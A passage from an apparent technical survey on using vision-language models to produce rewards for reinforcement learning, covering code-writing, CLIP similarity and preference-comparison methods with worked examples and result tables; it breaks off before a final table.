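One sentence can describe a drawer's progress because a single number measures it, but no single number describes the shape of a cloth. A parser might report that the cloth's top-left corner is 2 cm from its bottom-right corner, which would be true of both a neat diagonal fold and some crumpled heaps. The coordinates of a few hundred other points would distinguish the two cases, but the language model would then have to infer the cloth's shape from a long list of numbers.

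A VLM could write the caption from a camera image, which would remove the need for simulator state. But a reward has to reflect small improvements, and a VLM might well describe two slightly different heaps in the same words, leaving the language model with no difference to judge. This is a reason to have a VLM compare the images directly, as RL-VLM-F does.

### Reward programs that read pixels

A reward program can also work from images. *Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) introduces VLM-CaR, a method in which GPT-4 writes the program after seeing two pictures, one of the starting scene and one of the completed task. GPT-4 identifies the agent and the important objects, infers the goal from the second picture and divides the task into sub-tasks. For each sub-task, it writes code that finds the relevant objects in an image and code that checks whether the sub-task is complete.

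These programs use simple image processing to select pixels within a range of colours, trace the outline of each patch and count its corners. In one game from MiniGrid, a set of grid games, for example, the agent must fetch a key and open a door. GPT-4's code identifies the agent as a red shape with three corners, the door as a yellow rectangle, and the key as a yellow shape with more than four corners. The code treats the key as collected once the key vanishes from the picture, and the door as open once its outline changes from a square to a narrower rectangle.

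Venuto and colleagues used programs, rather than a VLM, to judge images during training. A program takes little compute to run, always gives the same answer for the same image, and can be inspected before use. Asking a VLM to judge every image would have been slow, and its answers might have varied from one call to the next.

GPT-4's first programs were often wrong, so the system tests each program on recorded attempts at the task, 2 by an expert agent and 100 by an agent acting at random. The program must mark each sub-task complete in both expert recordings and in fewer than 10% of the random ones. In MiniGrid, one program counted the key as collected whenever the agent came near it. It did so in 43% of the random recordings, so the system rejected it and asked GPT-4 for another.

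The test can miss some errors. If the task is to put several red blocks into bowls, a program that finds only one of them will report success too early and still pass. Venuto and colleagues did not see this happen, but they suggest also requiring the program to report success only near the end of an expert recording.

### The push reward, worked through

In Panda-Gym, a simulated arm pushes a green block onto a yellow target. The program first checks whether the block has moved from its starting position, then pays a reward for progress:

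r = (initial distance − current distance) / initial distance

The program measures both distances in the image. Suppose that the block starts 80 pixels from the target:

| Current distance | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 80 pixels | (80 − 80) / 80 | 0 |
| 60 pixels | (80 − 60) / 80 | 0.25 |
| 20 pixels | (80 − 20) / 80 | 0.75 |
| 0 pixels | (80 − 0) / 80 | 1 |
| 100 pixels | (80 − 100) / 80 | −0.25 |

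Dividing by the initial distance avoids converting pixels into centimetres, and reaching the target always earns 1. It also makes the reward more sensitive to errors in the block's apparent position when the block starts close to the target. If the arm hides part of the block and shifts its apparent centre by 4 pixels, the reward changes by 0.05 for a block that started 80 pixels away, but by 0.2 for one that started 20 pixels away. Perspective also distorts the reward, because the camera looks down at 45 degrees and a centimetre at the far end of the table covers fewer pixels than one at the near end.

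### How often the programs failed

Venuto and colleagues counted how many attempts failed before each program passed its checks. They used MiniGrid, Panda-Gym and three tasks from CLIPort, a system for training a simulated arm to sort and pack objects.

| Scene | Programs needed | Failed attempts | Hardest program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 7 | 13 | Check that the door is open (4 failures) |
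| Panda-Gym | 4 | 9 | Find the green block; check that it has moved (3 each) |
| Sorting blocks into a square | 3 | 10 | Check that the goal is complete (5) |
| Putting blocks in bowls | 3 | 10 | Check that the goal is complete (6) |
| Packing an M-shaped object | 3 | 17 | Find the M-shaped object (11) |

The 20 programs had 59 failures in total, or about three each, and only two programs were right at the first attempt. A person also had to assemble the finished pieces into one reward function. The counts come from an early version of GPT-4 with vision, and a current model would probably need fewer attempts.

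Venuto and colleagues made the scenes easier to interpret by keeping object colours constant. In MiniGrid every key and door was yellow, and in Panda-Gym the block was always green and the target always yellow. They report that MetaWorld is much harder because the robot has nearly the same colour as the objects it handles. Shadows, overlapping objects and low image resolution also cause trouble. A stronger VLM might write a better detector, but a program that relies on colour and outline will still have difficulty distinguishing a grey gripper from a grey drawer handle.

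Where the programs worked, they made learning faster. In a MiniGrid task with a key and a door on an eight-by-eight grid, PPO failed with the benchmark's sparse reward alone but succeeded with the programs' rewards added. The rewards also improved success rates in Panda-Gym. In CLIPort, Venuto and colleagues only checked whether the programs gave higher scores to more skilled policies, and did not train any policies with the rewards. On the sorting task, the programs clearly separated four levels of skill, but on the other two tasks they gave similar scores to an expert and to a policy that acted at random 30% of the time.

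In the experiments that trained policies, the agent received the benchmark's own sparse reward for success plus a bonus from the programs for each completed sub-task. The results show that rewards computed from pixels can speed up learning when a success signal is already available, but not that an agent could have learned the tasks from the pixel programs alone.

### Does Code as Reward need source code or state?

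Code as Reward generates its reward from images, without privileged state or environment source code. The prompts in Venuto and colleagues' preprint contain pictures and questions but no environment code, and the programs that GPT-4 wrote take images as input. Their July 2024 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML has the same abstract, which presents the method as a way to obtain rewards from "image-based observations". Luu and colleagues listed the method among those that require privileged state or environment source code, and Zhang and colleagues put it under state access, but both descriptions are wrong about how it generates its reward.

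The mistake may come from grouping together all methods that write code. Most of the others, including Eureka and Text2Reward, write programs that read simulator variables, whereas VLM-CaR's programs must first find the objects in a picture. Cardenoso and Caarls correctly describe VLM-CaR as a method in which GPT-4 starts from an initial frame and a goal frame, and its code is checked against recorded attempts.

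Instead of code and state, VLM-CaR needs a picture of the finished task, two expert recordings and a supply of random ones. Someone has to make the expert recordings before the agent starts learning. The published training runs also needed the benchmark's success signal, which a simulator normally computes from its state. In a real kitchen, a sensor or a person would have to supply that signal.

### Features from demonstrations

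A reward built with a VLM's help can still depend on simulator state, even if the VLM is shown pictures. *ELEMENTAL* (Chen, Moorman and Gombolay, 2024) gives GPT-4o pictures of a demonstration, the environment's source code and a description of the task. The pictures are successive poses overlaid in a single image for walking robots, and four key moments picked by an expert for a robot arm. GPT-4o then writes a set of features that are computed from simulator state, such as the distance from hand to handle.

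In Eureka, the language model also decides how much each term of the reward should count. Chen and colleagues consider language models poorly suited to this and leave the weights to inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour. The reward is a weighted sum of the features,

R(s) = θ₁φ₁(s) + θ₂φ₂(s) + …

where each φ is a feature and each θ its weight. The system trains a policy on the current reward, adds up each feature over an attempt, and compares the totals with those in the demonstrations. It raises the weight of any feature that the demonstrations contain more of than the policy's attempts do, and lowers the weight in the opposite case.

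For example, a reward for opening a drawer might have two features, closeness to the handle and how far the drawer is open, each with a weight of 0.5. If the demonstrations total 80 for closeness and 50 for opening, while the policy totals 90 and 10 because it hovers near the handle without pulling, subtracting the policy's totals from the demonstrations' gives −10 and +40. Dividing these differences by the sum of their sizes, 50, gives −0.2 and +0.8. With a learning rate of 0.5, the weights become 0.4 and 0.9, or about 0.31 and 0.69 after rescaling to add up to 1. The reward for the next policy therefore puts more weight on opening the drawer. After this stage, GPT-4o receives the remaining differences between the totals and revises the features.

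ELEMENTAL needs five demonstrations per task, and they must include the simulator's state so that the system can compute the features. Chen and colleagues obtained the demonstrations from policies already trained by reinforcement learning. The demonstrations replace the fitness function that Eureka uses to guide its revisions, but ELEMENTAL otherwise needs the same access as Eureka.

ELEMENTAL scored higher than Eureka on eight of nine Isaac Gym tasks, with an average improvement of 42.3% across the nine. That average includes one task counted as a 100% improvement because Eureka produced no working program for it. On the cabinet task, ELEMENTAL scored 0.36, Eureka 0.21 and the benchmark's own reward 0.40. ELEMENTAL scored zero on this task without pictures or with pictures of random behaviour. But random pictures gave the best result on pole balancing, so either the benefit of good pictures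 varies by task or the scores are noisy, since each is the best of only three runs. ELEMENTAL also took longer, averaging 168 minutes per task against 68 for Eureka.

Demonstrations helped most when the task differed from the standard version. Chen and colleagues changed the ant's task to running backward, and ELEMENTAL scored 9.30 to Eureka's 5.62. They suspect that GPT-4o had memorised the published Isaac Gym rewards, which would be less useful for a changed task.

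### Keypoints estimated from camera images

*A Real-to-Sim-to-Real Approach to Robotic Manipulation* (Patel, Yin et al., 2025) starts from a real scene, with no existing simulator or environment code. The method places numbered points on the objects in a camera image. Given this image and an instruction, such as putting a pair of shoes on a rack, GPT-4o writes code that calculates where the points on one object should go relative to the others. A hand-designed formula then rewards the robot for approaching the object, moving its points in the right direction and bringing them to their targets. It adds a bonus for success and penalties for faults such as dropping the object.

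After each step, GPT-4o receives a new image and chooses the next step. If a box takes up too much of the rack, GPT-4o can have the robot push it aside before placing the shoes. In ten attempts at this three-step task, the robot moved the box in eight, also placed the first shoe in five, and placed both shoes in four.

The policy for each step learns in a simulated copy of the scene, which takes about five minutes. To build the copy, Patel and colleagues first film every movable object from all sides and reconstruct its shape. Four fixed depth cameras record the table and the rack, and separate software estimates each object's position and orientation. The simulator can then supply exact positions during training. The method needs no privileged state at the outset because it reconstructs that state from images. On the real robot, the policy still relies on estimated object positions.

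Keypoints also made the reward easier for GPT-4o to specify. Patel and colleagues compared them with a version in which GPT-4o had to state the object's final position and three rotation angles:

| Task on the real robot | GPT-4o with keypoints | GPT-4o with positions and angles |
|---|---|---|
| Place a shoe on a rack | 70% | 30% |
| Push a shoe next to its pair | 60% | 20% |
| Push a book into place | 60% | 30% |
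| Reorient a book on a shelf | 70% | 20% |

Each figure comes from only ten trials. When people specified the targets, the two versions performed about equally well, so most of the difference seems to come from GPT-4o's difficulty with rotations. It also sometimes chose the wrong keypoints or used only one of an object's four.

The method works for shoes and books because it treats them as rigid. Their keypoints stay at fixed distances from one another, so the software can calculate every keypoint's location from a single estimate of the object's position and orientation. It cannot do this for a cloth because the corners move independently.

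## Scoring images by their similarity to a sentence

A similarity reward is a score for how well a camera image matches a sentence such as "The drawer is opened". A model computes it from the whole image, without keypoints or object positions. Nobody has to write a reward program, list state variables or record a demonstration.

### How CLIP turns a picture into a reward

Most similarity rewards use CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP is a VLM that outputs no text and consists of two neural networks, one for images and one for sentences. Each network converts its input into an embedding, a list of hundreds of numbers that can be thought of as an arrow in a space with as many dimensions. OpenAI trained the two networks together on images from the internet and their captions, turning the arrow for each image towards the arrow for its own caption and away from the arrows for other captions.

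Because images and sentences share one space, the angle between two arrows indicates how well a picture fits a sentence. The reward is the cosine of that angle. For an image embedding v and a sentence embedding w,

r = (v · w) / (‖v‖ ‖w‖)

which is 1 if the arrows point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose that embeddings had only three numbers and a length of 1, so that the cosine is just v · w. If "The drawer is opened" has the embedding (0.6, 0.8, 0), three images might score as follows:

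| Image | Embedding | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed drawer | (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 + 0 + 0 | 0.60 |
| Half-open drawer | (0.8, 0.6, 0) | 0.48 + 0.48 + 0 | 0.96 |
| Fully open drawer, in shadow | (0.48, 0.64, 0.6) | 0.288 + 0.512 + 0 | 0.80 |

The third number stands for something unrelated to the task, here the shadow. It makes the fully open drawer score lower than the half-open one, so an agent would get more reward by stopping halfway.

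### What a baseline sentence removes

Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models Are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a correction for such errors. Their method, VLM-RM, can take a second sentence that describes the scene without the goal, such as "a drawer". Let g, b and s be the embeddings of the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, all scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward with goal-baseline regularisation is

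R(s) = 1 − ½ ‖α · proj_L(s) + (1 − α) · s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on the line closest to s, and α is a number between 0 and 1. At α = 0 the formula reduces to the ordinary cosine. At α = 1 only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal counts, and the rest of the picture's content drops out.

In the example, suppose the baseline "a drawer" has the embedding (1, 0, 0). The half-open drawer then lies 70% of the way from baseline to goal, and the fully open one lies 90% of the way. At α = 1 their rewards are 0.964 and 0.996, so the fully open drawer correctly scores higher despite the shadow.

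The line between the two sentences may also leave out relevant information, which a high α would discard. Rocamonde and colleagues therefore treated α as a tunable setting and found that most intermediate values worked better than 0 or 1.

### What VLM-RM learned

The simplest test was CartPole, in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. The goal sentence was "pole vertically upright on top of the cart". In the standard version, an attempt ends when the pole falls, so even a constant positive reward would teach the agent to balance. Rocamonde and colleagues removed this rule to make sure the agent was learning from CLIP. The agent still succeeded every time for most values of α.

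In MountainCar, a car has to reach the top of a hill. With the standard plain graphics, CLIP's score peaked in roughly the right place but was so uneven elsewhere that no agent learned the task. Rocamonde and colleagues then added realistic textures to the car and the hill. With these textures and the baseline sentence, the score roughly followed the shape of the hill, and agents reached 100% success for most values of α.

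The main experiment used a simulated humanoid and eight poses, most of which would be hard to define in code. One of the researchers watched 100 attempts per pose and counted an attempt as successful if the humanoid held the pose at least half the time. Kneeling, the lotus position, standing up, raising both arms and doing the splits all reached 100%. Hands on hips reached 64%, and crossing the arms and standing on one leg never succeeded. Standing on one leg may be physically impossible because the humanoid has round feet. Hands on hips and crossed arms look much like ordinary standing, and Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that CLIP could not tell the difference. Adding a baseline sentence did not help with any of these three poses.

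These results depended on the graphics too. With the simulator's original colours and camera, kneeling succeeded 36% of the time. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view raised it to 100%. Changing the colours requires control over rendering, but a camera in a real kitchen would supply realistic images without it.

Model size mattered even more. Three smaller CLIP models scored 0% on kneeling, while the largest publicly available one scored 100%. The agreement between CLIP's rewards and human labels improved smoothly with size, so it would have been hard to predict which model would be good enough.

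### RoboCLIP and whole videos

A still image can show a pose but shows little about movement. *RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares a video of the whole attempt with a description of the task, which can be a sentence or another video. It embeds both with S3D, a model trained on clips of people doing everyday activities. The agent's only reward comes at the end of the attempt and equals the dot product of the two embeddings. Using CLIP on the last image of each attempt instead gave no useful signal.

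Agents rewarded for matching sentences such as "robot closing green drawer" learned to close a drawer, close a door and press a button in MetaWorld. They did better than two imitation methods that received a demonstration recorded as exact simulator states. On harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap, the robot sometimes approached the object but did not finish the task.

The text version is weaker because it works only if the scene resembles the videos that taught S3D to match pictures with words, and those contain no robots. In a simulated kitchen that didn't resemble them closely, Sontakke and colleagues replaced the text with one recorded demonstration from the same kitchen, and the agent learned all three tasks. The demonstration and the agent's video share the same unfamiliar look, so the remaining differences between them presumably reflect how the robot moves. The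 agent even copied a needless wrist twist from one demonstration.

RoboCLIP's results also relied on the benchmark's own reward, which Sontakke and colleagues used to pick the best saved policy after training for a fixed number of steps. They acknowledge that a person would have to make that choice in the real world.

### Fine-tuning on robot data

Another way to deal with unfamiliar scenes is to train the model further. *LIV* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) retrained CLIP on 90,000 video segments of people working in kitchens. It matches the final frame of each video with its caption, as CLIP's usual training would, but also trains the embeddings so that similarity to the goal rises steadily as the video progresses. The reward is the increase in similarity from one frame to the next.

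Ma and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on data from the robot's own environment. To test the rewards, a planner searched for the movements that scored highest, and Ma and colleagues counted how often these completed the task:

| Reward model | Simulated kitchen | MetaWorld |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0% | 18.2% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with CLIP's own training method | 3.2% | 30.7% |
| CLIP, fine-tuned with LIV's method | 15.2% | 45.3% |
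| LIV, before fine-tuning | 1.3% | 29.7% |
| LIV, after fine-tuning | 20.0% | 55.2% |

Human kitchen videos alone barely helped in the simulated kitchen. Most of the gain came from data recorded in that simulated kitchen, which adds the assumption that such data is available. The kitchen dataset held 12,500 time steps of demonstrations. The MetaWorld dataset held a million steps of random movement, with task descriptions derived from the simulator's true state, so the labels still depended on privileged state.

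Other methods have similar requirements. FuRL (2024) fine-tunes its model with the task's true sparse reward, as Koussios, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Enhancing VLM Reward Models Through Structure-Aware Fine-Tuning*. Their method, SAFT, replaces labels with facts about the task that a person supplies. In CartPole, for instance, a pole leaning 15 degrees left should earn the same reward as one leaning 15 degrees right, so SAFT trains the model to give mirror images equal scores. Another version makes changes in reward proportional to changes in state, which requires state values.

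SAFT brought the rewards closer to the true reward on all four tasks tested, and agents learned faster than with goal-baseline regularisation. However, Koussios and colleagues had first trained the model on the true reward so that every method started from the same partly working model. The main results therefore don't show that SAFT can fix an off-the-shelf CLIP model. SAFT also could not fix models that failed to interpret the scene at all.

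### Three attempts to reproduce the results

Researchers who later used these methods as baselines disagree about how well they work. Wang and colleagues tested CLIP and a similar model, BLIP-2, on seven tasks as baselines for RL-VLM-F, which learns from a VLM's comparisons of images. Each solved only CartPole. The text version of RoboCLIP did poorly on the three MetaWorld tasks: opening a drawer, pushing a football into a goal and sweeping a cube into a hole. In the original paper, RoboCLIP had learned three other MetaWorld tasks from text.

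A year later, Luu and colleagues reran CLIP and RoboCLIP on the same three MetaWorld tasks as baselines for ERL-VLM, which learns from a VLM's ratings. Both did better than Wang and colleagues had reported. The scores were useful for learning, but performance often rose and fell during training. Luu and colleagues do not explain why their results differ from the earlier ones. The wording cannot be the reason, because they used the same task descriptions, and they also used Wang and colleagues' code for CLIP.

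Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-AR3L*, provide a third set of results, again with the same sentences for CLIP. They also tested CLIP directly on 100 pairs of images per task, to see how often it identified whether the second image was closer to the goal:

| Task | Correct on image pairs | Success of the best saved policies |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 67% | 100% |
| Straighten a rope | 54% | 100% |
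| Push a football into a goal | 56% | 100% |
| Sweep a cube into a hole | 47% | 67% |
| Open a drawer | 7% | 33% |
| Move a glass of water | 48% | 0% |

Guessing would be right about half the time, so an accuracy of 7% means that CLIP systematically scored the wrong picture of the drawer higher. Yet the 33% success rate suggests that the agent learned to open the drawer in one of the three training runs. Chen and colleagues report the best policy saved at any point in training, which favours rewards whose results fluctuate. An agent that learns to open the drawer and later loses the skill counts as successful by this measure, even though it would look poor on an averaged learning curve.

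This may explain why Chen and colleagues' figures are so much higher than Wang and colleagues'. It does not explain the gap between Wang and Luu, who both reported performance throughout training. Each study used only three to five runs per task, so chance may account for some of the difference. All three teams were also comparing CLIP with their own method. None found CLIP dependable, but two found that it could teach some manipulation, so the view that it works only on CartPole seems too pessimistic.

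### Why the scores are noisy

CLIP learned from captions, so its scores depend on how a goal is phrased. Chen and colleagues report that a statement of the finished result, such as "The drawer is opened", works better than an instruction. Even a well-phrased sentence may not help CLIP detect small differences. Captions on the internet often mention a drawer but rarely how far it is open, so training probably does little to help CLIP distinguish a drawer open by 5 cm from one open by 10 cm.

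The camera's position affects the score because the model can use only what is visible. *Reward-Zero* (2026), whose method uses CLIP, reports noisier signals when the relevant objects are small or partly hidden. A robot's gripper often hides a drawer handle when grasping it.

Images unlike those in the training data cause further errors, as happened with the plain MountainCar and the original humanoid. An agent can make this worse as it learns, because trial and error produces poses and arrangements that people seldom photograph.

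### Similarity rewards in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use similarity rewards, partly because they are fast to compute. In *Reward-Zero*'s tests, CLIP took about 5 milliseconds per image, while a VLM that wrote a caption took about 2 seconds. CLIP's speed lets a system score every step of training instead of one step in 25 or 50.

Much recent work uses similarity for reward shaping, giving extra rewards for progress to guide learning. *Reward-Zero* does this with single images, and *MVR* (2026) with videos from several cameras. *DriveVLM-RL* (2026) applies similarity rewards to autonomous driving. VLM-RM and RoboCLIP remain common baselines.

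*Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) adds a CLIP bonus to the task's existing reward. CLIP scores each image by its similarity to a set of sentences describing good situations and to another set describing bad ones. The good score provides the bonus, which the method scales according to the gap between the two scores. The bad score helps set how heavily training penalises unsafe behaviour. Both scores require only images and sentences, but someone still has to supply the task reward.

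## Learning a reward from AI comparisons of images

A similarity reward scores each image separately. In RL-VLM-F (Wang et al., 2024), a VLM instead compares two images and chooses the one that better achieves a goal such as "to open the drawer". A small neural network learns a reward from thousands of these choices, called preference labels, and the policy trains on that reward.

### How RL-VLM-F works

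RL-VLM-F builds on PEBBLE, a 2021 method that learns rewards from an annotator's comparisons, and uses a VLM as the annotator. The policy and the reward network both start with random settings. Training then repeats six steps:

1. The policy acts in the environment. The system stores its experience in one buffer and the camera images in another.
2. Every few thousand steps, the system draws random pairs of images from the image buffer.
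3. The VLM receives each pair with the goal sentence. It describes the first image, then the second, and then any difference between them in terms of the goal.
4. A second prompt repeats the questions and the VLM's description, and asks for a single number: 0 if the first image is better, 1 if the second is better, or −1 if the description is unsure or finds no difference. The system discards pairs labelled −1.
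5. The reward network trains on the labels collected so far.
6. The system recomputes the reward of every stored step with the updated network, and the policy continues training.

The last step matters because the policy learns from old experience as well as new. Without it, the same drawer position could earn −0.3 in one stored step and 0.5 in another, depending on when the system recorded each one.

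On the MetaWorld tasks, the VLM compares 40 pairs of images every 4,000 steps, an average of one pair per 100 steps, while the reward network scores every step. The network is small by current standards, with four layers for MetaWorld and 18 for the tasks with rope, cloth and water.

### Turning comparisons into rewards

The labels say which image is better but not by how much. To get numbers from them, RL-VLM-F uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the network gives the two images rewards r₁ and r₂, the model assigns the second image this probability of being the better one:

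P(second is better) = exp(r₂) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

The loss, which training tries to make small, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the VLM's choice:

loss = −ln P(the image the VLM chose)

Suppose the network assigns a reward of 0.2 to an image of a nearly closed drawer and 0.8 to an image of a half-open one. Its predicted probability that the second image is preferred is then e^0.8 / (e^0.2 + e^0.8), or about 0.65. If the VLM chooses the second image, the loss is −ln 0.65, about 0.44. If it chooses the first, the loss is −ln 0.35, about 1.04. Training raises the reward of the chosen image and lowers that of the other, and the loss gradient with respect to these rewards is nearly twice as large when the VLM's choice differs from the network's prediction.

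Only the difference between the two rewards affects the probability, so rewards of 0.5 and 1.1 would give the same result. The method is fairly tolerant of random mistakes. If the VLM picks the half-open drawer in 80% of similar comparisons, the loss is lowest when the rewards differ by ln(0.8 / 0.2), or about 1.39. At 60%, that difference falls to about 0.41, but the half-open drawer still gets the higher reward. The order reverses only if the VLM is wrong more than half the time.

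### Why not ask for a score?

Wang and colleagues compared RL-VLM-F with a simpler baseline, VLM Score, in which the VLM rates each image from 0 to 1. Both used the same number of queries and the same network design, and RL-VLM-F did better on every task.

A score is harder to give than a comparison because it needs a fixed scale. If a drawer open by 5 cm gets 0.3 in one query, a drawer open by 10 cm has to get more in the next, even though the VLM no longer has the first picture. In a comparison, the VLM has both pictures and only needs to pick the better one.

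Scores also carry little information early in training, when almost every image shows a failure. On the drawer task, the reward learned from scores stayed at zero throughout a recording of an expert opening the drawer. Wang and colleagues think the VLM had given most training images a 0, so the network could keep its average error low by always predicting 0. Comparisons can still rank one failure above another, but they can't establish that the task is complete, since the better of two images may show a barely open drawer.

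### The 2024 experiments

Wang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F on seven simulated tasks, with five training runs each. They used Gemini-Pro for six tasks and GPT-4V for folding cloth. Both models are now several generations old.

| Task | Pairs per round | Steps between rounds | Maximum number of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a drawer; push a football into a goal; sweep a cube into a hole | 40 | 4,000 | 20,000 each |
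| Balance a pole on a cart | 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Straighten a rope; move a glass of water | 100 | 5,000 | 12,000 each |
| Fold a cloth diagonally | 50 | 1,000 | 500 |

RL-VLM-F beat every baseline that also used only images and a sentence for the reward, including CLIP and RoboCLIP.

A more demanding baseline used labels computed from the benchmark's own reward instead of the VLM's labels. RL-VLM-F matched or exceeded this baseline on six of the seven tasks. It fully straightened the rope and moved the glass without spilling.

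The exception was the cloth, which Wang and colleagues had used to argue for images over code. Gemini-Pro performed poorly on it, possibly because cloth requires more complex visual reasoning. GPT-4V did much better, but its usage quota limited the experiment to 500 comparisons. The resulting fold was closer to a diagonal than any baseline's, but worse than the fold learned using labels from the benchmark's reward. The task was also simpler than it sounds, because the robot already held the correct corner and only had to choose where to put it down.

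### When the VLM's labels are right

To measure label accuracy, Wang and colleagues sorted image pairs into ten groups by how much the two images differed in task progress. As the difference grew, correct labels became more common, and wrong labels and answers of −1 became rarer. The trend was clearest for the pole, drawer and football tasks. On every task, the VLM gave more correct labels than wrong ones.

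Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, put numbers on this pattern. They took pairs of frames from one successful recording per task and varied how many frames apart they were. The table gives averages for five open-weight VLMs, prompted to answer only when the evidence was clear:

| Frames apart | No preference | Correct when the VLM chose |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 75.9% | 61.5% |
| 6–10 | 70.5% | 84.9% |
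| 11–20 | 67.4% | 97.1% |
| 21–30 | 48.3% | 99.2% |
| 31 or more | 28.3% | 99.7% |

These conditions are favourable because later frames of a successful recording nearly always show more progress. Images from an agent's own attempts can be harder to rank. For example, one image may show the gripper holding the handle of a closed drawer, while another shows the drawer slightly open but the gripper no longer holding the handle.

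In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) found much lower accuracy with Ovis2, a 16-billion-parameter VLM. For each task, they showed it every pair from a set of 100 images, in both orders. It was right 59.4% of the time for pressing a button and 54.7% for opening a window, but only 47.7% for opening a drawer, where always choosing the same position would score 49.5%. Ovis2 strongly favoured the second image, choosing it in 93% of the drawer comparisons.

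The system draws its pairs in random order, so each kind of image comes second about half the time and the labels affected by this bias tend to cancel out. The learned reward varies less between images, which slows learning, but the bias alone does not give a closed drawer a higher reward than an open one.

### Describing the images first

Wang and colleagues also tested a single prompt that asked for the label directly. It led to lower success on three of four tasks. Later results suggest that the benefit of a separate description depends on the VLM. Chen and colleagues measured label accuracy on ten tasks for their method VLM-AR3L, using 100 image pairs per task. Averaging their results over the tasks gives:

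| VLM | Label only | Description, then label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 56% | 68% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 57% | 67% |
| Phi-3.5 Vision | 61% | 58% |

The strongest model did not improve, so Chen and colleagues used the short prompt with it. Phi-3.5 did best with an even simpler prompt, a yes-or-no question about whether the second image was more likely to achieve the goal.

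The original prompt worked poorly for Wu and colleagues because their VLM favoured the later image and attributed details of one image to the other. They had it analyse each image separately before comparing the two. With this change, policies learned tasks on which the original prompt had failed.

### Better than ground-truth labels?

The VLM's labels beat the benchmark's on the cube-sweeping task, and Wang and colleagues suspect this is because the benchmark also rewards grasping. Of two images with the cube equally far from the hole, the benchmark's reward ranks the one where the gripper holds the cube higher. Nothing in the VLM's input favored grasping, since its goal sentence did not mention it and its images did not show the arm.

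This is plausible but untested. Removing the grasping term from the benchmark's reward and generating the labels again would test it directly, but Wang and colleagues don't report doing so. The term cannot be a complete obstacle, because when Chen and colleagues trained agents directly on a reward that included it, the best saved policies succeeded every time.

The wording of the goal may also have helped. The VLM was instructed "to minimize the distance between the green cube and the hole", rather than to sweep the cube into the hole. That instruction already includes a good measure of progress, and a person who turned it into code would also have left out grasping.

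Wu and colleagues later obtained a similar result on six other MetaWorld tasks, including the football task. RL-VLM-F averaged 65.1% success, compared with 51.4% for PEBBLE with labels from the benchmark's reward. The two methods chose their image pairs differently, so label quality may not explain the gap. Still, training with a VLM's labels can evidently lead to higher success than training with labels from a hand-written reward.

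### VLM-AR3L: rewarding progress as well as position

RL-VLM-F gives each image a single score, which Chen and colleagues call an absolute reward. They point out two weaknesses. The scores shift as the network learns about new situations, so the same expert recording received quite different rewards after 512,000 training steps than after 942,000. Some tasks also can't be captured by one score per image. If an agent must keep moving clockwise around a ring, three o'clock is better than twelve, six better than three, nine better than six, and twelve better than nine. No four numbers can satisfy all of these comparisons. In a test on such a ring, an agent with an absolute reward failed to learn.

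VLM-AR3L, published in July 2026, therefore trains a second network on the same labels. This network compares the current image with the one from 16 steps earlier and produces a relative reward. It makes the comparison twice, once in each order. Let p⁺ be its confidence that the current image is better, and p⁻ its confidence that the earlier one is better when the order is reversed. The relative reward is

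- +1 if p⁺ is above 0.52 and p⁻ is below 0.48
- −1 if p⁻ is above 0.52 and p⁺ is below 0.48
- 0 otherwise

If p⁺ = 0.70 and p⁻ = 0.25, the two answers agree and the agent receives a reward of 1. If p⁻ is instead 0.60, the network has favoured whichever image came first, so the reward is 0. The agent's total reward is the average of the absolute and relative rewards, so an absolute reward of 0.4 and a relative reward of 1 give a total of 0.7.

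On six of Wang and colleagues' seven tasks, all except the cloth, RL-VLM-F and VLM-AR3L both reached 100% success, so these tasks could not separate them. Four tasks in Minecraft did:

| Minecraft task | RL-VLM-F | VLM-AR3L | Hand-written dense reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fight a spider | 53% | 85% | 99% |
| Milk a cow | 50% | 95% | 38% |
| Shear a sheep | 47% | 70% | 67% |
| Hunt a cow | 29% | 52% | 58% |

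The figures are averages over three runs, using the best policy saved in each. RL-VLM-F's results varied more between runs, with standard errors of 22 to 38 percentage points, compared with 10 or less for VLM-AR3L. Much of VLM-AR3L's advantage may therefore come from failing less often.

Chen and colleagues also had a VLM judge progress directly at every step, without training a separate network. This needed about 20 times as many queries and worked less well. They attribute the difference in performance to training, which smooths out inconsistencies in the VLM's answers.

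### Choosing pairs the VLM can judge

Choosing pairs at random wastes many queries. When Wu and colleagues reran RL-VLM-F on the drawer task, the VLM gave no preference for 55.5% of the pairs. Their method SPEAR, from October 2026, trains a small network to predict from two images whether the VLM will prefer one. It multiplies this probability by the label's expected value to the reward network and queries the pairs with the highest products.

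| To reach 30% success on the drawer | RL-VLM-F | SPEAR |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | 1,640 | 960 |
| Queries that produced a label | 729 | 676 |
| Total time | 13.6 hours | 9.1 hours |

The two methods needed nearly the same number of usable labels, so almost all of the savings came from avoiding unanswerable queries. Another test used a simulated annotator with the typical error rates of five VLMs. Success on the drawer was 14.0% with random pairs, 21.0% with pairs chosen only for their expected value, 69.7% with pairs chosen only for answerability, and 80.7% with pairs chosen for both.

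SPEAR also changes how the agent explores, and this part of the method uses more than images. The agent first trains on a reward program that a VLM writes from a description of the environment's interface, as in Text2Reward. The program may use quantities that a real robot could measure, such as distances between objects, but not the simulator's goal coordinates. Once this reward stops rising, the agent switches to the reward learned from comparisons.

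Because of this design, Wu and colleagues tested a code-writing method and an image-based one side by side, a comparison missing from the original RL-VLM-F and ERL-VLM papers. Their success rates near the end of training were:

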